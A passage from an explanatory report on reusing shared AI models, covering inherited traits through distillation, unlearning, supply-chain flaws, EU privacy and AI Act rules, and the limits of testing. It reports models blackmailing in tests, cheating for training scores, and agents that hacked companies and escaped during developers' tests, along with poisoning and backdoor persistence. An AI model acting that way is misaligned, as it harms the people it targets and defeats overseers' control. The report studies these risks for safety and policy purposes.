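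Removing the prompts that mentioned dates had almost no effect on the habit of doubting the year. Keeping those prompts but replacing Gemini's answers with another model's removed the habit. The team doesn't think this is subliminal learning in the strict sense, because the starting weights differed. The remaining answers may contain milder signs of the habit, or they may suggest a general character that includes it.

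*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) found much the same with open models from different companies. Gemma 4 31B blackmailed in nearly every run of the test. After Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super trained on Gemma's answers to unrelated prompts, its blackmail rate rose from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the 4% of prompts that involved role-play left the rate at 26%, but replacing Gemma's answers to those prompts with another model's lowered it to 8.7%. Blackmail did not pass to a smaller Qwen model, so this kind of transfer isn't reliable either.

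Larch's maker would do better to supply good answers where it can, as well as deleting bad ones. It would still need to know which prompts matter, and role-play was not an obvious place to look for blackmail.

### Ten generations of owls

The original experiments covered only one step from teacher to student, and Xie and Hu suggested testing whether traits last through several steps. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested ten steps in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B to express a preference for owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on number lists from the fine-tuned model. They trained another fresh copy on the first copy's lists, and so on.

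When asked to choose an animal, the first model mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and to 21.1% in the tenth. If it had kept falling by the same share each generation, it would have been only about 0.3% by the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

When the researchers removed the default system prompt used in training, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls. But their activations were still shifted in the owl-loving direction, and adding this shift to the original model made it mention owls about 19% of the time. Testing a model under one prompt can therefore miss a trait that appears under another.

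The experiment covered only three chains, and the researchers picked two of the starting teachers because most of their output passed the filter. The filter removed nearly all the output of some other teachers, leaving little data to transmit the trait. Each generation also restarted from the same base model, the most favourable condition for transfer. A chain of models from different companies would probably lose the trait much sooner.

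### Learning from text about AI

A later model can also pick up behaviour from text that anyone can read. The web contains novels about murderous computers, news reports about chatbots that lied, and research papers on how models deceive people. A model trained to continue such text may learn that AI systems behave this way.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained models on synthetic documents that discussed whether Claude, the company's model, cheats to get high scores in training. The documents did not demonstrate cheating, but they made the models cheat more or less often, depending on what the documents claimed. Later training removed the most serious cheating but not all of the effect.

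*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this from the start of pretraining, in models with 6.9 billion weights. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Training the models as assistants weakened both effects but did not eliminate them. Because the experiment deliberately varied the documents, it is good evidence that they caused the changes, though only in models far smaller than today's leading ones.

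Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) reports similar improvements in Claude. The company trained Claude on stories about AI systems acting admirably and on AI-written documents about its constitution, which states how Claude should behave and why. Both improved its behaviour, and the gain lasted through reinforcement learning.

Training Claude on a small set of conversations in which it advised people on ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour to zero on tests where it faced a dilemma itself and could act on it. Training directly on situations like those in the test was less dependable. It brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but that model still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations very different from the test.

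The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reports the company's explanation of the original problem. The success of the new documents fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, since good examples could help reduce blackmail regardless of what caused it.

The influence of stories and articles doesn't depend on shared starting weights, so one popular novel could affect models from every company. But developers can find such text with an ordinary search and decide what to do about it. If Larch's maker removed every article about AI systems that deceive people, Larch 2 might behave better, but it would be less able to help the hospital's staff recognise such deception.

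## Can a flaw be removed after others have built on the model?

Suppose Larch's maker discovers that Larch reveals the woman's phone number. The maker has to repair Larch, then get the repair to the law firm, the volunteer, the start-up and everyone else who built on the old version. Most research concerns the repair itself. Only retraining the model without the data is certain to work, and that repair is also the hardest to pass on.

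### Training again without the data

Exact unlearning produces a model that nobody could distinguish from one that never trained on the data. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the data, so the definition compares probabilities:

Pr[U(A(D), x) ∈ O] = Pr[A(D without x) ∈ O]

for every set O of possible models. Here A is the training procedure, D the training data, x the item to remove and U the unlearning procedure. Retraining from scratch satisfies this automatically. King and Saade (2026), in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, a Stanford policy brief, conclude from earlier research that it is the only certain way to remove specific data. But it could cost Larch's maker millions of dollars, and another request might arrive the following week.

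Bourtoule and others proposed a faster exact method in 2021. The developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers by vote. To remove an item, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The developer also saves copies of each model during training, so that retraining can start just before the item first appeared. In their tests, this was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on shopping records, 2.45 times as fast on pictures of house numbers, and only 1.36 times as fast on ImageNet, a much harder set of pictures.

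The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. With S shards and k items scattered among them at random, the expected share of models to retrain is

1 − (1 − 1/S)^k.

With 20 shards, deleting one item means retraining 5% of the models on average, deleting ten means retraining 40%, and deleting a hundred means retraining 99%. If seven pages contained the woman's number, Larch's maker would have to retrain about six of the 20 models.

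Sharding also works poorly for language models. All 20 models would have to run to produce each word. Each would also learn the infant dose from about two pages instead of 40, so splitting the data to simplify deletion makes rare facts harder to retain.

Training with differential privacy and a small ε comes close to exact unlearning in advance, because the model would hold little of the post to remove.

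### Suppressing what a model knows

Approximate unlearning changes the finished model instead. A common method trains it in reverse on the unwanted text, while training it normally on other text:

min_θ [ L_keep(θ) − λ · L_forget(θ) ]

L_keep is the loss on text the model should still predict, L_forget is the loss on the unwanted text, and λ sets the balance. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) cites work showing that this balance is crucial. L_forget can grow without limit, so if λ is too high, the program keeps raising L_forget and damages the model's other abilities. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of deletion rights and machine learning, warns that a model may get much worse as a developer removes more data.

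Larch's maker can find the pages that contain a phone number, but knowledge about bioweapons is spread over many documents. Rando and colleagues point out that removing that knowledge also conflicts with keeping the model's expertise in biology and virology.

The developer also has no reference model for comparison. It would need to be Larch retrained without the data, and a developer who could afford to retrain Larch wouldn't need an approximate method. TOFU, a benchmark that Maini and others introduced in 2024, avoids this problem by fine-tuning models on questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Testers then try to remove what a model learned about some of these authors and compare the result with a model that never learned about them. The comparison is fair, but the task is easy because no other training text mentions these authors.

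A model that no longer answers a question may still hold the answer. Deeb and Roger (2024) made models unlearn a set of facts, fine-tuned them on some of those facts, and asked about the rest. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy, although the fine-tuning data didn't contain the answers. Łucki and others (2024) fine-tuned on ten unrelated examples and restored most of the dangerous knowledge that a leading unlearning method had suppressed.

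The law firm could therefore undo a repair by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites a case in which fine-tuning on subjects such as chemistry brought back unlearned answers about business. The paper finds that overlap in topic, which researchers had mostly blamed, plays a limited role, and it puts more weight on similar sentence structure. A developer therefore can't prevent relearning just by warning customers away from certain subjects.

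Quantization can undo unlearning without any training. In tests by Zhiwei Zhang and others, published in 2025, models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove, but 83% after 4-bit quantization. The methods they tested change the weights only slightly, to protect the model's other abilities, and rounding can cancel the change. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.44 and both values round to 0.47, the quantized weight is the same as before. The volunteer's laptop version of a repaired Larch might still output the phone number.

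Removing the effects of poisoned data is no easier. In another 2025 paper, Pawelczyk and others gave several unlearning methods the exact examples an attacker had planted, and the methods still failed to remove the effects from image classifiers and language models. In practice, a developer would often have to find the planted examples first.

Unlearning can even expose the data it is meant to remove. Graßhoff and colleagues describe attacks that compare a model before and after unlearning, some of which recovered the deleted data with high confidence. These attacks also work against exact unlearning. They are a particular problem for open-weight models, because anyone who kept the old version can compare it with the new one.

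### More durable repairs

The best results come from models that never learned the unwanted material. O'Brien and others filtered text about biological threats out of their model's training data, and the model resisted later fine-tuning on the subject while keeping its unrelated abilities. Researchers at Anthropic reported a more modest result in 2025. Their filter removed about a third of a model's advantage over random guessing on questions about weapons of mass destruction, with little effect on its other abilities.

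Filtering works only if the developer knows before pretraining what to leave out. If it finds out later, it has to pretrain a new model. Two methods from 2025 try to reduce this work. Lee and others first suppressed knowledge in a model, then added noise to a copy of its weights and trained the copy on the suppressed model's outputs. Because those outputs contained little of the unwanted knowledge, the copy mostly didn't relearn it. In small models, the removal was as hard to undo as retraining on perfectly filtered data, and it took 60–80% as much computing as that retraining.

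Shilov and others instead trained a model to concentrate its knowledge of a chosen subject in a particular set of weights, which they could then delete. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after a standard unlearning method. These results are encouraging, but nobody has shown that either method works at the scale of today's leading models.

The hospital's quickest protection is a filter on Larch's answers. Larch's maker could block the phone number within minutes, but the number would stay in the weights, and anyone running a downloaded copy could leave the filter out. Another drawback, King and Saade point out, is that the company has to keep the number to recognise it.

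### Passing on a repair

If the repair is a small change to Larch's weights, the law firm may be able to apply the same change to its own copy. Let θ₀ be the old Larch, θ₀′ the repaired one and θ_A the contract version. The firm would use

θ_A′ = θ_A + (θ₀′ − θ₀).

Bhardwaj and others tried something similar in 2024 to restore refusals that fine-tuning had weakened. They added a fixed set of weight changes to the fine-tuned models. The rate of harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% in models fine-tuned with a small set of extra weights, and from 9.2% to 1.5% in fully fine-tuned models.

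Retraining Larch changes every weight, so the difference between the old and new models is useless as a patch. The law firm would have to fine-tune the new Larch on its contracts again. Whoever made the merged model would have to wait for new contract and medical versions, and the start-up would need to collect another million answers. The patches that are easy to share come from approximate unlearning, which further training or quantization can undo.

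Larch's maker also has to find the derived models. The French data protection authority, CNIL (2026), offers a tool called Genmod that traces the ancestors and descendants of open-weight models. One of its purposes is to find other models that may have kept personal data that a given model memorized.

Genmod updates its map every week from public Hugging Face records, so it misses the many derived models that list no parent. Graßhoff and colleagues call derived models that nobody can properly trace "models in the dark". Companies in the chain usually know only their direct suppliers and customers.

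### Warnings that stay with the original

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) measures how far models spread despite public warnings. The researchers took 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security scanner had flagged and searched for them in public code, software packages, derived models and applications hosted on the site.

| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models found there | Extent of use |
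|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuning | 136 | 419 derived models |
| Hosted applications | 657 | 1,239 applications |

Most of the flaws they examined closely were in the model's file. Many developers have saved models in pickle, a Python format that can contain program code as well as numbers. The code runs when someone loads the file, so a malicious file can take over the computer. A newer format, Safetensors, stores only the numbers and some descriptive information.

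One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative in sentiment, has more than 655,000 downloads and appears in 449 code repositories and 82 hosted applications. Other people have fine-tuned 24 models from it, and only four of those have moved to Safetensors. Most of the 24 had not been scanned, though several triggered warnings about the file format. The scanner's warning about the original model stayed on that model's page, so people using a derived model might never see it.

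Programmers also did little to protect themselves. Nguyen and colleagues found 533 places where code loaded a flagged file in a way that could run hidden code. In 272 of them, the loading function had no safeguard, and in the other 261, the programmer had left out or switched off an available one. None of the common patterns of use included checking where the model came from.

The study counts potential exposure and doesn't show that anyone was attacked. A reference to a model in a program's code doesn't prove that the program ever ran, and the most frequently referenced model was one that Hugging Face uses for testing. The scanner may also have flagged some harmless files.

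Flaws in the file format are easier to repair than learned behaviour. Converting a pickle file to Safetensors removes the hidden code but leaves the weights unchanged, so a backdoor in the weights would survive. Scanners can look for suspicious code in a file, but no scanner reliably finds learned backdoors. A derived model saved in Safetensors is also free of the file flaw, though it may still have inherited a learned one.

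The failure to pass on warnings probably carries over. If 20 of 24 derived models kept an old format when a simple conversion was available, we shouldn't expect their makers to repeat an expensive fine-tuning run. Ordinary software has tools that alert programmers when a component has a known flaw, but Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models.

Some good security advice can also delay repairs. Hugging Face recommends that programs request one exact version of a model. This protects them if an attacker replaces the model, but they won't receive a repaired version until somebody changes the request.

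### When a model contains personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people ask a company to correct their data or, in certain cases, delete it. Whether these rights cover a model's weights depends on whether the model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, set out a test for anonymity in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

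A model counts as anonymous if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or obtain it through queries, even by accident. This must hold for every one of those people, and against all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Regulators may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can reach. The EDPB notes that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

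Larch would fail if a stranger could extract the woman's number with reasonable effort. It might still fail after approximate unlearning, because anyone can download Larch and try to recover the number by fine-tuning the model on a few examples. This is cheap enough that a regulator could well consider it a reasonable means.

If the woman's request is valid, Larch's maker must also notify anyone it shared her data with, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If it has made the data public, it should take reasonable steps to inform others who use the data. But a company that publishes weights may not know who downloaded them.

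Experts disagree about whether she could demand retraining. Graßhoff and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that she could, because no other method has a proven guarantee. They also quote CNIL's view that a company may in principle refuse because of the very high cost. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* accepts that these rights cover models that aren't anonymous, but calls for realistic and proportionate solutions.

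CNIL also accepts that companies generally can't identify a particular person inside a model, which could give them another reason to refuse. Graßhoff and colleagues worry that this could become a dangerous loophole. The woman would have a better case than most people, since she could show that Larch produces her number.

### Using a model that someone trained unlawfully

Suppose a regulator finds that Larch's maker collected its training data illegally, and that Larch still contains some of it. The regulator could fine the company, restrict its use of the data or order it to delete part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, it could order the deletion of the whole dataset or of Larch itself, as long as this is proportionate. It could also consider whether the company can retrain.

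A finding against Larch's maker would not automatically make the law firm's copy unlawful. The EDPB tells regulators to decide case by case, and to consider whether the firm made an appropriate check before using Larch. The firm should have asked where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had already found a violation, and looked more closely if its use of Larch posed greater risks to the people in the data. This is difficult when the provider doesn't disclose its training data.

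But if Larch's maker makes the model anonymous before the firm uses it, the GDPR no longer applies to running the model, and the earlier violation doesn't affect the firm. The GDPR would still apply to any personal data about clients that the firm enters. Larch's maker would have to provide evidence that the model is anonymous, because the EDPB says that an assertion is not enough.

The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete models as well as data when they misled customers about how they would use the data. King and Saade think such orders are unlikely for data scraped from the web, much of which is public.

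### Rulings and proposals since the Opinion

In May 2025, a higher regional court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. It accepted, in a preliminary case, that Meta could rely on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that doesn't require people's consent but requires the company to weigh its interests against theirs. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a bank, that data with names replaced by codes may be personal data for one organisation but not for another that can't identify the people. The case didn't concern AI, but a company using someone else's model might try a similar argument.

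EU governments have since proposed changing the law, in a position that the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the amended law would state explicitly that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. Many developers already rely on it, but whether they may has been disputed. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) criticises the plan as weakening data protection.

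The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then agree on a text with the Council. If Parliament accepts the Council's version, regulators may find that fewer models were trained unlawfully. But White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data. A model that reveals someone's phone number could therefore still fall under the law.

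## Why can testing not settle whether a shared model is safe to reuse?

Suppose Larch's maker repairs Larch, tests it 10,000 times and finds no failures. This result doesn't prove that Larch itself is safe, let alone that it is safe for the hospital, the law firm and everyone else who builds on it.

### What 10,000 clean tests show

If Larch fails on a share p of inputs and the tests are independent, the chance that n tests all succeed is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the p at which this chance is down to 5%:

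(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

A model that passes all 10,000 tests could still have a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would have been less than 5% likely. A model that people use a billion times a day could therefore fail about 300,000 times a day. The true number may be far lower, but these tests can't show that.

Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 3 billion tests with no failures. Computers could generate the answers, but an expert checking one a minute would need about 25,000 working years. An automatic judge is faster but misses some failures. If it catches only half of them, the limit after 10,000 tests with no detected failures doubles from 3 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000.

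The limit also applies only to the error rate averaged over all kinds of input. If only 20 of the tests concerned the metabolic disease, Larch could be wrong on up to 14% of questions about it. If the 10,000 tests consisted of 1,000 questions, each worded ten ways, they might provide little more evidence than 1,000 independent tests, which would raise the overall limit to about 3 in 1,000.

### When the inputs change

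The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the inputs Larch will receive, and reuse breaks this assumption. If no kind of input is more than w times as common in the new setting as in the tests, then

failure rate in the new setting ≤ w × failure rate in the tests.

The odd abbreviation appears in one in five notes on the ward that uses it, compared with one in 10,000 of Larch's training notes. If the tests had the same mix as the training notes, w is 2,000, and the limit rises from 0.03% to 60%. There is no limit for a kind of note that never appeared in the tests.

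The surrounding software changes too. The hospital adds its own instructions, shortens long notes to fit, and may let Larch search patient records or send messages. Even the same output would have different consequences, because an invented dose that is harmless in a quiz can harm a patient when it appears in a discharge letter.

### Do a model's test results hold for its fine-tuned versions?

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the fine-tuned model may fail on inputs that the original passed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned two base models on two datasets and tested 150 saved copies. Models could get different harmfulness scores even when they differed only in their random seed, which controls chance events such as the order of the training examples. Scores also depended on the dataset and on the temperature used to generate answers, and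 many of these effects were substantial. If the law firm tests its copy of Larch and later repeats the fine-tuning on the same contracts, it needs to test the new copy too.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that conclusions about how fine-tuning affects safety can change with the benchmark and the judge. Some fine-tuned models wrote incoherent text, which automatic judges rated unreliably. The paper recommends first deciding what the fine-tuned model should be able to do, then comparing safety at that level of ability. Otherwise, a method meant to protect safety might seem to work only because it stopped the model from learning its task.

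Many organisations download models that others have fine-tuned instead of fine-tuning their own. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines such models, typically three or four for each base model, and treats them as a supply-chain risk because users might not repeat the original safety training. The sample favours well-documented models and includes some whose makers removed refusals on purpose, so we can't use it to estimate how common the loss of safety is.

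Testing a random sample of derived models would give a better estimate, but the same arithmetic applies. If 30 randomly chosen descendants of Larch all passed, up to about 10% of the others could still fail. Drawing the sample would also be hard because most models on Hugging Face have no parent listed.

These studies are good evidence against relying on the original model's score, but they don't show how to use it to predict how a fine-tuned copy will perform. Comparing the two models directly is more promising, and it let Fetterman anticipate one of the security model's weaknesses before testing that model on rewritten scripts.

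### Proving what caused a harm

Suppose a baby gets the wrong dose because a doctor relied on one of Larch's letters. The family's lawyers suspect that unchecked medical forums in the pretraining data caused the error. To find out, someone would have to retrain Larch without the forums, keep everything else the same, and compare how often the two models give a wrong dose.

If the error rate is p₁ with the forums and p₀ without them, the share of the original model's errors that would not have happened without the forums is at least

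(p₁ − p₀)/p₁.

With rates of 3% and 1%, this is two-thirds, or more if leaving out the forums also causes some new errors. The lawyers could then say that the forums were probably, but not certainly, to blame.

One retrained model wouldn't be enough, since two training runs can differ by chance. Training five models with the forums and five without would take ten pretraining runs, each of which could cost millions of dollars. Testing every combination of 20 such choices would take more than a million runs.

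Experiments on small models, such as the poisoning tests by Souly and colleagues, are cheaper, but they can't show that particular documents caused Larch to give a particular answer.

Even a perfect experiment wouldn't show how to divide the blame. Say Larch gets 1% of doses wrong, and the hospital's pharmacist, who checks every letter, misses 10% of the errors. One letter in 1,000 then goes out with a wrong dose. Either a flawless Larch or a flawless pharmacist would have prevented all of these cases. By the experiment's measure, each is responsible for 100% of the harm, so deciding who should pay requires a legal or moral rule.

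Outsiders can't run these experiments because they lack the training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 kinds of information they might disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, although the criteria were stricter and some of the companies were different. Companies met on average only 15% of the criteria on properties of the training data, such as its size and languages, and eight companies met none.

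No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlap with the questions it uses to test its models. This omission is serious because a model trained on the questions may pass by reproducing memorized answers. Only IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests.

Six companies, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, didn't explain how they number and retire versions of their models. If Larch's maker updated Larch halfway through 10,000 tests that found no failures, only the last 5,000 would apply to the current version, and the upper limit on its failure rate would be 6 in 10,000.

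### What each side can see

Larch's maker knows how it trained Larch and can see the requests that reach its servers. It can't see whether a doctor corrected a letter before sending it, or what the volunteer's laptop version writes. The hospital can see the letters and the patients but not the weights. The law firm has the weights, but it can't tell from billions of numbers what the model learned or where it learned it.

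Developers also publish little of what they know about how people use their models. Wan and colleagues found that companies met 25% of the criteria on usage data and 29% of those on impact, which include naming the main outside products that use the model. Six of the 13 companies, including Google, Meta and DeepSeek, met none of the usage criteria. No company gave detailed figures for how much people use its flagship model, though Anthropic had published findings from a million consumer conversations.

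A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a company is well informed. Developers can earn some points by saying they lack the information and naming whoever has it. IBM and Writer, which sell to businesses and had the best scores for usage data, said their customers don't tell them how much they use the models or for what. Making developers publish everything they know would therefore provide only part of the missing information. Customers would also have to report problems to the developers.

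### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on both sides. A company that develops a general-purpose AI model and puts it on the EU market under its own name is the model's provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", meaning it could do harm on a large scale.

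| Who | Main duties | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model; a copyright policy; a public summary of the training content | Since August 2025, or from August 2027 for older models |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | All of the above, plus testing against attack, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and cybersecurity | Same dates |
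| Someone who becomes a provider by modifying a model | Documentation of the changes and the new training data | Same dates |
| Provider of a chatbot or content generator | Telling users that they are dealing with AI; machine-readable marks on the output | Since August 2026, with marks on older systems due by December 2026 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Managing risks, testing and documenting the whole system | From December 2027, or August 2028 for systems inside regulated products |
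| Organisation that uses a high-risk system | Following the instructions, assigning people to oversee the system, monitoring how it works | Same dates as for its provider |

Suppose Larch has 10 billion weights and was trained on 5 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, its training took 3 × 10²³ operations, so Larch is a general-purpose model but far below the threshold for systemic risk. Its maker must tell companies that build on it what tasks it is for, how to integrate it, and what kinds of data it was trained on and where they came from. The hospital's software supplier would learn more than it could from testing, but it still wouldn't get the data itself.

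Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk, but they must publish the weights, the architecture and information on use. If Larch qualified, its maker wouldn't have to prepare separate documentation for the law firm. The firm's copy is also one of the hardest to repair.

Most people who fine-tune a model don't become its provider. The legal practice Freshfields explains that the Commission asks whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes it does if the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The firm would have to train Larch on about 1.7 trillion tokens of contracts to exceed that threshold. If it didn't know how much computing Larch's training took and couldn't estimate it, the threshold would be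 a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

This threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it is a poor measure of danger. Training on a few harmful examples can remove most of a model's safeguards, and merging two models needs no training at all. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

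### Enforcement so far

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced a dedicated channel for companies that build on a model to report its provider. The hospital's software supplier could use it if Larch's maker refused to provide the required documentation.

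Supervision is split much as knowledge is. The AI Office supervises models and any systems built by the same company as the underlying model. National authorities supervise most other systems. If a separate supplier built the hospital's software, one regulator would examine Larch and another would examine the software, and both might miss how a fault in one led to harm in the other.

National enforcement has been slow to start. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. The AI Office has strong legal powers, including demanding access to a model, imposing fines and having a model withdrawn. But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began.

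The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a report that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such conduct. On 5 December, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

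These would be the first formal cases under the rules for general-purpose models. But the agents escaped during the developers' own tests, so the cases are unlikely to settle who is responsible when a customer's altered copy causes harm.

### Where should the protection go?

One view is that repairs should focus on the shared model. Its maker has the training data, specialists and computing power, and a single repair protects everyone who calls the model through its maker's servers. There is no good alternative for memorized data, such as a person's phone number, because only keeping it out of the weights protects every copy.

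Sharing a model also lets people pool evidence. If 1,000 hospitals each run 200 tests without a failure, each hospital alone can only put the failure rate below 1.5%. With all 200,000 results, they can put it below 0.0015%, as long as they share those results and use the same version in much the same way.

The main weakness of this approach is that the maker can't know what will count as a failure in each use. A toxicologist needs answers that a school's chatbot should refuse to give, so any single setting will be wrong for some users. Later fixes also don't reach copies that people have already downloaded.

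Others would put the effort into each deployed system, since that is where the harm occurs. The hospital knows which mistakes are dangerous. It can test Larch on its own notes, which are the right sample for its purposes, and it can restrict what Larch does. Suppose Larch gets the dose wrong in one letter in 1,000. Without finding the cause, the hospital can check each letter against a drug database, and if that catches 99% of the errors, only one letter in 100,000 goes out with a wrong dose.

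However, thousands of organisations would have to do similar work, and many of them lack the skills. *Safety Direction Adapter* proposes a safety patch to make this easier. Users can add it to a fine-tuned model without further training, though the paper doesn't claim that it restores safety perfectly. And a fraudster who runs Larch on his own laptop has no reason to install any safeguard.

This is the best argument for building society's capacity to absorb failures. Banks can delay unusual payments, software companies can fix security holes faster, and hospitals can keep enough staff to work without Larch for a day. These measures help against models that no regulator can reach and failures that no tester thought of. Many would be worth having anyway, because people commit fraud and make mistakes without AI.

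Spare capacity is harder to plan when many organisations depend on one model. Suppose ten hospitals share an emergency team, and each needs it on 1% of days. If their failures are independent, two or more hospitals need the team at once on only 0.4% of days. If all ten rely on Larch and fail together, they all need the team on the same 1% of days, and nine go without it.

Society can't absorb every kind of harm, either. A bank can refund a stolen payment, and the woman can change her phone number, but a patient whose diagnosis has leaked can't make it secret again. Resilience also shifts part of the cost to people who never chose to use the model, such as a bank's other customers, who pay for its fraud losses through higher fees.
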